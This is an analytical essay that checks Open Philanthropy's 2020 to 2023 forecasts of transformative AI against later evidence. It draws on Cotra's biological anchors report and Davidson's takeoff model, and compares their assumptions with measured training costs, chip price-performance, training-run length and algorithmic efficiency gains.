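# How Open Philanthropy's 2020 to 2023 AI forecasts have fared against later developments

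## The reports and how they turned computing trends into dates

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, funds many causes, including work to reduce catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff wrote a series of reports on when AI might become powerful enough to change the world economy, and how quickly the change would come. Two of the reports turn computing trends into dates. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft usually called Bio Anchors, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tom Davidson then built an economic model on top of Ajeya Cotra's, in a report released in 2023, to estimate how fast AI would go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all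 of it.

The foundation wanted dates because its grants depended on them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, Cotra said the most important threshold was whether TAI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, AI risk deserved more money relative to other causes, and a funder could make fairly specific bets about which institutions and kinds of model would matter. If TAI had no plausible route to arriving within 30 years, slower investments such as work with high-school students would look better. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's co-founder, had already put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more in a 2016 blog post.

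Cotra told Filan that in the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the computing power of the human brain and expected human-level AI once that much computing power cost $1,000 or $10,000. Extending the fall in computing prices gave a date somewhere between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had left out most of the cost. A computer powerful enough to run a brain is little use without the right program, and modern AI produces that program through training, in which a model adjusts itself over an enormous number of examples. Bio Anchors is mostly an attempt to estimate what that training would cost.

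The series runs as follows:

- Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computation. His unit was the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication inside a computer. In the summary that Open Philanthropy posted, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at its tasks.
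- Cotra's draft of Bio Anchors carries the date July 2020. She started from Carlsmith's estimate and worked out what it would cost to train a model somewhat larger than that.
- Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, took another route to the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI). His method, as the research group Epoch AI summarises it, treats each calendar year as one trial at building AGI, with a constant chance of success.
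- Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is about danger more than dates. He estimated how likely it is that AI systems which seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.
- Cotra published an update in August 2022 and moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040, a change that Rose Hadshar records in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison of Cotra's inputs with the answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament.
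- Davidson's report on takeoff speeds followed in 2023.

### From a trend to a date

Training computation varies so widely that forecasters count it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Davidson's median guess for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP, 13 OOMs more.

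That second figure is a training requirement: the computation that would be enough to train TAI or AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody in 2020 could have paid for it. Davidson, in Open Philanthropy's takeoff report, spells out the thought experiment. Give the experts of 2020 that much computation, and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run, and they could train AGI. By AGI he means AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. ("Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority.)

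On the other side of the comparison is the largest training run, the final training of the most computation-heavy model to date, without the experiments that came before it. Three quantities determine how much it amounts to:

effective compute of the largest run = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the first two terms gives physical computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a given level of performance takes, so if researchers reach the same level with half the FLOP, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute converts physical computation into the amount needed for the same performance with the algorithms of a base year, here 2020. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. One report treats better algorithms as raising the effective compute of a run, and the other treats them as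 lowering the requirement the run has to meet. This choice doesn't affect the date.

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in OOMs per year. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by 0.30/T OOMs per year.

An invented example shows how these trends produce a date. In year 0, the largest run costs $10 million and a dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁴ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency is set to 1 in that year. TAI would take 10³⁰ FLOP with year 0 algorithms, which leaves a gap of six OOMs. Spending doubles every 2 years, which adds 0.15 OOM a year. FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years, which adds 0.12 OOM a year apiece. The total is 0.39 OOM a year, or a factor of about 2.5, so the largest run meets the requirement after a little over 15 years.

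Changing the rates moves the date a good deal. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year instead, and nothing else changed, the crossing would come between year 10 and year 11.

Of course nobody knows the requirement. What a forecaster can do is spread probability over many possible values and see when the line reaches each one:

| Requirement, in base-year FLOP | Chance that this much is enough | Year the largest run reaches it |
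| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁸ | 25% | 10 |
| 10³⁰ | 50% | 15 |
| 10³³ | 75% | 23 |

The last two columns together give the forecast, which is a 25% chance by year 10, 50% by year 15 and 75% by year 23. Cotra's calculation has the same form but a far wider spread. She told Filan that her distribution for the requirement covers about 22 orders of magnitude. She built it from six comparisons with brains, genomes and evolution.

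The output is the year in which the computation becomes affordable, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the year in which TAI arrives. She told Filan that TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised models transformed the economy before anyone could train a single model to do it alone, or later if developers had the computation but lacked the data or simulated environments to train on.

The case for treating computation as the bottleneck was partly historical. Epoch AI's 2022 guide to Bio Anchors points out that many deep learning methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computation. It also compares a ten-billion-fold growth in training computation since 2010 with a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency for image recognition since 2012. Another reason was that computation has a unit of measurement, unlike "data" and "ideas".

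### What Cotra put in and what came out

Her best-guess inputs and the resulting probabilities, mostly as Epoch AI sets them out:

| Quantity | Bio Anchors, best guess |
| --- | --- |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every 2 years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy |
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after 6 OOMs |
| Computation needed for a fixed result | Halves every 2 to 3 years, with a limit that varies by anchor |
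| Probability of TAI before 2030 | About 8% |
| Probability of TAI before 2050 | About 47% |
| Probability of TAI before 2100 | About 78% |

Cotra's draft, which Hadshar quotes at length, based its spending forecast on how much a company could raise. At the end of 2019 Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Cotra thought a large technology company might borrow another 10% to 50% of its market value for a project as lucrative as training a transformative model. She concluded that an AI company could plausibly spend hundreds of billions of dollars on such a project by 2040. She expected the whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, to cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, and she settled on $100 billion for the run itself. Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every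 2.3 years, which she gave as about two.

Projected spending grows faster before 2025 than after it. To reach $1 billion by 2025, the cost of the largest training run had to double roughly every six months from 2020. Cotra thought this pace was consistent with recent growth and affordable for a company like Google. To set the ceiling of 1% of GDP, she looked at American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Once spending reaches the ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year.

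She had two trends for chip prices, a fast older one and a slower one from 2008 to 2018. She was unwilling to extrapolate the slower trend over a period several times longer than the decade it came from, and a technical adviser told her that, judging by Nvidia's newest chip, the A100, the doubling time for value seemed closer to 2 to 2.5 years than to 3.5. She started her estimate of algorithmic progress from a measurement on image classifiers, where the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers cannot yet tune for it directly, as they can for an image benchmark.

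From 2025 on, the three rates add up to about 0.4 OOM a year, so each extra OOM in the requirement should delay the date by about two and a half years. Davidson's comparison of the two models in Open Philanthropy's takeoff report agrees with this for the middle of the range, where raising the requirement from about 10³³ to about 10³⁶ FLOP moves the Bio Anchors date seven years, from 2043 to 2050. The next three OOMs add 12 years, moving the date to 2062, because by then spending has reached its ceiling. The price of computation eventually stops falling too. This slowdown is one reason the probability rises only from 47% to 78% in the second half of the century. Another is that Cotra set aside 10% for the possibility that all her biological comparisons are far too low.

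Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account from 2021, that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months of thought would then have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. He described the forecast as the point where this falling cost meets a rising budget, which he thought could pass $1 trillion.

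Sources give different medians for the same model. Epoch AI gives 2052, and Davidson used 2053. Cotra chose the round number 2050 as her own median to avoid suggesting more precision than the method has. Karnofsky wrote of a roughly 50% chance by 2055, and Hadshar gives the probability by 2050 as 46%. Sources also differ slightly on the inputs. Hadshar lists a spending doubling time of 2.5 years, which was the starting value in Cotra's spreadsheet, and halving times for algorithms of 2 to 3.5 years. None of these differences matters much next to 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about the compute requirement.

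When Ajeya Cotra posted the draft for comment, she wrote that the estimates were "very much in flux", that she had not yet worked in all the feedback she had received since July, and that there might well be errors. She asked people not to share the main graphs on social media. In a notice at the top of the draft, she calls it a work in progress that does not represent the foundation's institutional view. Hadshar quotes her as saying that she considered the chip-price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her quantitative estimates, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component.

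Despite that candour, work in AI governance had drawn on the results within two years, according to Epoch AI's guide, whose author suspected they had also been a major influence on the views of AI safety researchers. Karnofsky considered Bio Anchors the best available method for making a best guess, but less trustworthy than, for example, a model of how an epidemic spreads. He said Cotra herself expected it to be too aggressive about the next few years and too conservative about dates more than 50 years away. He suspected it was too conservative overall.

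### What Davidson changed

Bio Anchors extends its trends as though the AI systems of the 2030s and 2040s would not affect them. But a system that falls short of TAI could design chips, improve training algorithms or make companies richer, all of which would make the trends steeper. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI turned into code, adds this feedback. At each step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and converts it into the share of tasks that AI can automate. That automation speeds up software research, hardware research and economic growth, which raise the effective compute of the largest run in the next step.

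He also replaced Cotra's extrapolations of past price and efficiency trends. He estimated how much progress each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced in the past, then forecast the spending. In his model, after governments and companies "wake up" to what AI is worth, spending on the largest training run can keep growing well beyond the point where Cotra's levels off, up to about 1% of *world* GDP.

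Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible. He took the training requirement from Cotra's distribution, raised by one OOM because AGI is a higher bar than TAI. The results, beside hers:

| Probability | Bio Anchors (TAI) | Full Takeoff Model (AGI) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2031 | 2029 |
| 50% | 2052 | 2043 |
| 80% | after 2100 | 2070 |

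By Davidson's figures, the median moves from 2053 to 2043. He attributed about six years of the difference between the models to the help that AI gives before it reaches AGI, and about two to faster growth in spending. He also estimated that letting a trained model think for longer, which can make up for a smaller training run, shortens his best-guess timeline by about five years. These effects do not simply add up, because other features of the model push the date back. The gap in years understates the difference between the models, because Davidson's date is for AI that could do essentially all cognitive work, while Cotra's is for AI that may fall short of that.

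Despite the added complexity of Davidson's model, its result still depends heavily on the training requirement, which neither forecaster could measure. For readers who found his requirement too high, Davidson reran the simulations with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, and the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2033.

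## Spending, chip prices and the size of training runs

Nobody can yet measure the training requirement in Cotra's comparison, but researchers can measure the other side, spending and hardware. Her best guess was that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years and the price of computation halving every two and a half. Her 2025 figure can now be compared with actual spending, and nearly two years of evidence cover what followed.

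### The billion-dollar run

When Cotra wrote, the most expensive training run in a published paper was for AlphaStar, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. The run took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. In a passage Hadshar quotes, Cotra guessed that companies had already trained unpublished models two to eight times larger. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. She believed there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that earned little. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

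The case for such steep growth rested partly on a 2018 OpenAI blog post, which estimated that the cost of the largest runs was doubling every 3.6 months. Later analysis with more data put the doubling time closer to six months. After technology shares fell in 2022, Cotra said a billion-dollar run by 2025 had become a little less likely. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a forum review of her numbers, judged the figure too high, and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest run to cost only $35 million by 2024.

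Cotra's guesses for the first few years were too high. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Those were the most expensive runs anyone had announced by then, and neither cost more than half the $80 million that Cotra expected by the end of 2021.

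The cost of a training run depends heavily on the accounting method. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, so by purchase price, a training run had almost reached $1 billion in 2023. Cottier and colleagues instead count only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity. They assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 OOM a year because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, which leaves a one-year-old chip worth about 72% of its purchase price. They also tried multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices, which gave totals about twice as high on average. Cotra started from a rental price and later marked it down for bulk discounts, so her $1 billion figure belongs somewhere between Cottier and colleagues' two methods.

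Costs grew at about the same rate by either method. Cottier and colleagues found that, among models in the top ten for computation at their release, costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If costs rose at that rate from GPT-4's $40 million, they would reach about $290 million in mid-2025, almost exactly Cotra's conservative case, and $1 billion around the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate of 3.5 times a year. At that rate, costs would reach about $670 million in mid-2025 and $1 billion that autumn.

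Other estimates vary just as widely. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* used $380 million for 2025, with a range from $55 million to $1.5 billion. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

Judged by the two extrapolations from GPT-4, Cotra's level was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, and her date was a few months to a year and a half too early. That is fairly close for a quantity that had to grow more than a hundredfold in about five years.

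### The rest of the compute bill

An AI lab spends far more on computation than its largest training run costs. It also pays for small-scale experiments, failed runs, testing and fine-tuning the finished model, and running it for customers (inference).

Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model, for models up to 2023, took 1.2 to 4 times as much computation in total as the final training run. In the four models they studied most closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, including their equity. On these figures, a whole project cost roughly two to eight times as much as its final run, close to the 2 to 10 times that Cotra assumed.

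The gap is now much wider across a whole company. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A $1 billion training run would have been about 6% of that. One estimate puts inference at 44% of OpenAI's computation, which would leave about $9 billion for all research and training.

That estimate appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, which examines why developers had not scaled up their runs as much as people expected. A really big run would probably have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Josh You of Epoch AI called this "pretty irresponsible", because the company needs the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. He also pointed out that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require increasing capacity tenfold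 each year, which he considered unrealistic.

Total spending has still kept rising. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. On Cotra's path, the largest training run of 2026 costs $1.4 billion, and the whole project around it costs between $3 billion and $14 billion. Both companies are spending well above that range, but much of their money pays for inference, which Cotra's projects did not include.

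In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. Cotra based her ceiling on spending partly on the Apollo program, and AI companies are now spending about as large a share of the economy in one year as Apollo took in its four peak years. Her ceiling applied to a single training run, however, and nobody is close to spending 1% of GDP on one. The current spending buys data centres that will train many models and serve customers for years. Still, it shows that private companies can raise money on the scale of a national megaproject.

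With sums this large, the growth also looks hard to sustain. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that five of the largest spenders, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations brought in by the third quarter of that year. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A few laboratories can grow faster than the industry only until they are using most of its chips. After that, Epoch AI estimates, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. With spending starting at $1 trillion, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically, a kind of feedback that Davidson included in his model. Cotra forecast that spending growth would drop sharply in 2025. A drop does look likely, but some years later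 than that.

### What a dollar buys

Under Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years, a dollar buys 1.32 times as many FLOP each year. She expected much of the medium-term gain to come from chips specialised for AI. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training, and keeping memory closer to the arithmetic could cut total costs by a factor of about 3. Switching from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, which are less precise but take less computation to process, could cut costs by another factor of 2. For the longer term she looked to optical computing, three-dimensional circuits and other technologies that might not work out. She considered the forecast murky beyond about 2040.

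The measured rates are all somewhat faster than hers:

| Estimate | FLOP per dollar, yearly growth | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's forecast from 2025 | 1.32 times | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, rate used in its study of run length | 1.35 times | 2.3 years |
| Cottier and colleagues | 1.38 times | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 times | 1.7 years |

These estimates differ mainly in what they count. Cottier and colleagues used a rate for GPUs working with 32-bit numbers, which leaves out one-time gains from lower precision. An older Epoch AI series compares leading GPUs at their release prices and includes each GPU's share of the server's cost. Epoch AI's newest estimate divides the combined peak performance of all major AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, excluding servers.

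The newest rate is based on only twelve quarters, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Nearly all the improvement came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year before then and by roughly 100% a year afterward. A longer comparison gives the same average, though. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years, which is also a doubling every 1.7 years.

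However, purchase prices alone don't determine what a developer pays. Google's TPU v6e delivers almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip before Blackwell, largely because Google pays its manufacturing partners a lower margin than Nvidia charges its customers. Rental prices can even move in the opposite direction from purchase prices. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, which Epoch AI attributed mostly to Anthropic and OpenAI buying up capacity.

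Doubling every 1.7 years instead of every 2.5 gives a result about 2 times larger after five years and about 7 times larger after fifteen. Even so, her rate has held up well, unlike her starting level.

Her 2020 draft assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP, which at her rate of improvement becomes 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. In August 2022 she decided that the assumption had been too low from the beginning, for three reasons that Hadshar lists:

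- Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful.
- She had used the public price for renting a V100, about $1 an hour. Big companies pay two to three times less.
- She had assumed that a training run gets a third of a chip's peak speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Developers had since raised this share, known as utilisation, to about half.

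The product of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 is a little over 9, so the figure for 2025 rose from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Cotra did not change the rate of improvement. A correction of nearly one order of magnitude moves the dates in the middle of her forecast about two and a half years earlier.

Later data allow a check of the corrected level. At Epoch AI's prices, a dollar's worth of H100 performs about 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at peak on 16-bit numbers, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in a year. The chip loses about 28% of its value in that year, so each dollar of lost value buys 4.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed, or 2.2 × 10¹⁸ for a run that gets half of peak. AI chips account for only about 44% of the cost of a run in Cottier and colleagues' breakdown, and the rest goes to servers, networking and electricity. Including those costs leaves a little under 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

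This is a rough estimate and could be off by a factor of two. It suggests that Cotra's original figure for 2025 was too low by a factor of a little over 2 and her corrected one too high by about 4. The corrected figure is close to how much computation a dollar would buy if chips always ran at peak speed and everything around them were free. The switch to the A100 is one likely reason for the overestimate. According to Hadshar's summary, Cotra counted the newer chip's extra power, but more powerful chips also cost more.

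Hadshar reached a different verdict using 2023 data. Even Cotra's corrected figure for 2025 already looked out of date compared with the estimate of FLOP per dollar that Epoch AI had published by then. Estimates of FLOP per dollar can easily differ by a factor of four, depending on whether they use peak or realised speed and whether they include the whole cluster or only the chip.

### Longer runs

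Neither Cotra's formula nor Davidson's has a separate term for how long a run lasts. Duration affects both through spending, because running the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much. It still matters when interpreting the trend, since a company can spend more on a run without buying more chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, training computation has grown since 2018 probably mainly because developers use more chips at once, though longer training and better hardware have also contributed. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. If the cost of a run rises 3.5 times a year and a factor of 1.4 comes from longer training, the hardware budget has to rise only 2.5 times a year. That happens to match the growth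 Cottier and colleagues found in what developers paid to acquire their hardware.

This can't go on for long. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting earlier gives more training time, but it also commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year. A run of length L that finishes on a fixed date must start L years before it, so its effective compute is proportional to

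L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Epoch AI's central estimate is the same 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6 to 14. The faster the field improves, the shorter the best training run. On current trends, leading developers will reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be any time from August 2025 to September 2029. If their clusters kept growing at the same pace after that, training computation would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. To keep up the old rate, they would have to build clusters faster or spread a single run across several.

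### Level and growth

A forecast can be wrong about how large something is at the start, about how fast it grows afterwards, or about both. For the starting level in 2025, Cotra's inputs as she corrected them in 2022 give

$1 billion × 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar = 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast is between seven and eight times too high. At a little under 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, training Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million. The forecast is therefore too high by a factor of about 2 on spending and about 4 on computation per dollar.

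With the level she used in 2020, the same multiplication gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20% below the figure for Grok 4. This was partly luck, because she had overestimated the spending and underestimated what it would buy, and the two errors nearly cancelled. When she corrected only one of them, the forecast for 2025 got worse.

Cotra's growth rates look much too low at first sight. In her forecast, from 2025 on, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year and FLOP per dollar by 1.32, so physical computation grows by 1.87. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison, using a 2025 report card by John Crox, and concludes that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated yearly growth.

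But the measured trend starts in 2020, and Cotra had spending quadruple every year until 2025 to reach $1 billion. Cheaper chips add a factor of 1.32 a year, so her forecast implies that training compute would grow 5.3 times a year, very close to what Epoch AI measured. If she made an error, it was in expecting growth to slow after 2025.

A growth rate that is too low soon outweighs a level that is too high:

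| Year | Cotra's growth from her 2020 level | Cotra's growth from her 2022 level | Grok 4, then 5 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2028 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.3 × 10²⁸ |

If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will catch up with the corrected forecast in 2027, and even at 3.6 times a year they will do so in 2028. If spending on the largest run starts from $500 million in 2025 and grows 3.5 times a year, it will reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of American GDP around 2030, rather than in the early 2040s as her own rates imply. The limits on capital spending make it doubtful that this trend will continue for that long.

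Developers disclose so little that it is hard to tell whether training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since 2025. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025, and it counts only large models that developers have announced and whose training computation it can estimate. By its count, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, someone would have completed a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. No such run is publicly known, so either growth has slowed, as Cotra expected, or the largest runs are secret. OpenAI and Anthropic could afford a run that size from their 2026 budgets, but that doesn't show that either has trained one.

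A secret training run could also change the verdict on 2025, because Cotra was forecasting the largest run anyone had completed, published or not, and she expected a delay before the public heard of it. If a company completed a run eight times the size of Grok 4's that year without saying so, her corrected level was right. That would have been very hard. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run of 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need nearly a million of them for three months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, so for much of 2025 the run would have needed every chip the company had. Google owned more, the equivalent of about 5 million by the end of the year, but probably less than half of its computation went to DeepMind.

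A secret run twice the size of Grok 4 is much more plausible, and at the same prices it would have cost about $1 billion, so Cotra's spending forecast may turn out to have been right. Secret runs would not affect the accuracy of her corrected figure for FLOP per dollar, which depends on chip prices and performance.

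## How fast algorithms became more efficient

Algorithmic efficiency, the remaining term in Cotra's formula, is harder to measure than spending or chip prices. Researchers have to choose a level of performance and work out how much computation it took to reach that level in different years. The result depends a good deal on the level they choose and on what they count as an algorithm.

### The measurement Cotra started from

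Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tested how much computation later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test photographs in the ImageNet collection. They trained later classifiers from scratch, mostly using open-source code, and counted the FLOP each one took to reach that score. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's computation, because it made 1/22 as many passes through the training images and each pass took half as many FLOP. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months over those seven years.

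The 44-fold saving depended on some fairly small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the later models' learning-rate decay schedules, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

Hernandez and Brown thought their result probably understated progress at the frontier of AI. It covers only the years after AlexNet, so it leaves out the advances that first made AlexNet's performance possible, which they thought could amount to a factor of 100 or more. Progress was also faster on the few other tasks they measured. In machine translation, the computation needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

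Cotra instead slowed the rate to one halving every two to three years. In the draft passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she also considered commercial optimisation software, whose solving time had halved about every 13 months over two decades, and a second-hand summary of an older survey of six fields, with halving times from 13 to 36 months. She thought such figures would overstate progress towards TAI, partly because researchers can't yet tune algorithms for it directly and partly because halving the computation needed to train it might take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would prefer to speed the rate up.

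Davidson kept a doubling time of 2.5 years as a conservative choice and said a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer. But in the summary of Open Philanthropy's takeoff report, he wrote that software was "already doubling roughly once per year".

### Later measurements

Two years after Cotra's draft, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) returned to ImageNet in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They collected published results, starting from a dataset of 124 models, rather than retraining old models. They then fitted an equation that predicts a model's accuracy from its training computation, training data and year. If a later model did better than an earlier one with the same computation and data, they attributed the difference to algorithms. They found that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

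Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their rate is faster. Retrained models run on modern software libraries, so an old classifier benefits from some of the progress that the experiment is meant to measure. AlexNet's accuracy is also easy to reach by modern standards, and algorithms matter more for harder targets. Astral Codex Ten uses the second reason to explain Cotra's error, noting that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

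Hernandez and Brown's easier target explains little of the gap between the two studies, most of which probably comes from their methods. Erdil and Besiroglu find a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60%, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%, so nearly all the variation comes from the very top of the range. AlexNet gets about 63% on this stricter measure, which counts only a model's first guess. Near that level, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is still less than 8 months, half of what Hernandez and Brown found.

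For a forecast about AI that does cognitive work, language is a better guide than photographs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted passages from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They began with a known scaling law, in which a model's error L falls as its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D grow:

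L = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger N and a larger D, and estimated how fast these "effective" quantities grow each year. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up, and the doubling times T combine like this:

1/T(compute) = 1/T(parameters) + 1/T(data)

For example, if better algorithms doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8. Ho and colleagues also measured a doubling time of roughly eight months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. They tested around 90 versions of the equation to see how much its form affected the result. Doubling every eight months means a gain of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to three.

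Over five years, the two rates lead to very different results:

- With a halving time of 2.5 years, efficiency grows by 2^(5/2.5) = 4 times.
- At three times a year, it grows by 3⁵ = 243 times.

The second figure is about 60 times the first, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more. Cotra expected 0.4 orders of magnitude a year from all three of her trends together, so the difference equals more than four years of progress at that rate.

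Anson Ho, who co-led the language study, surveyed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Updated data gave the same central estimate, a threefold gain per year, but the 95% interval now ran from 1.5 to 64. Over five years, the upper end would mean a billionfold gain, which is hard to take seriously. The lower end would mean a 7.6-fold gain, still almost twice what Cotra's rate would give.

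Cotra's reason for slowing the rate, that TAI is a much broader target than one benchmark, can also be checked to some extent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale, with a slope α for each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

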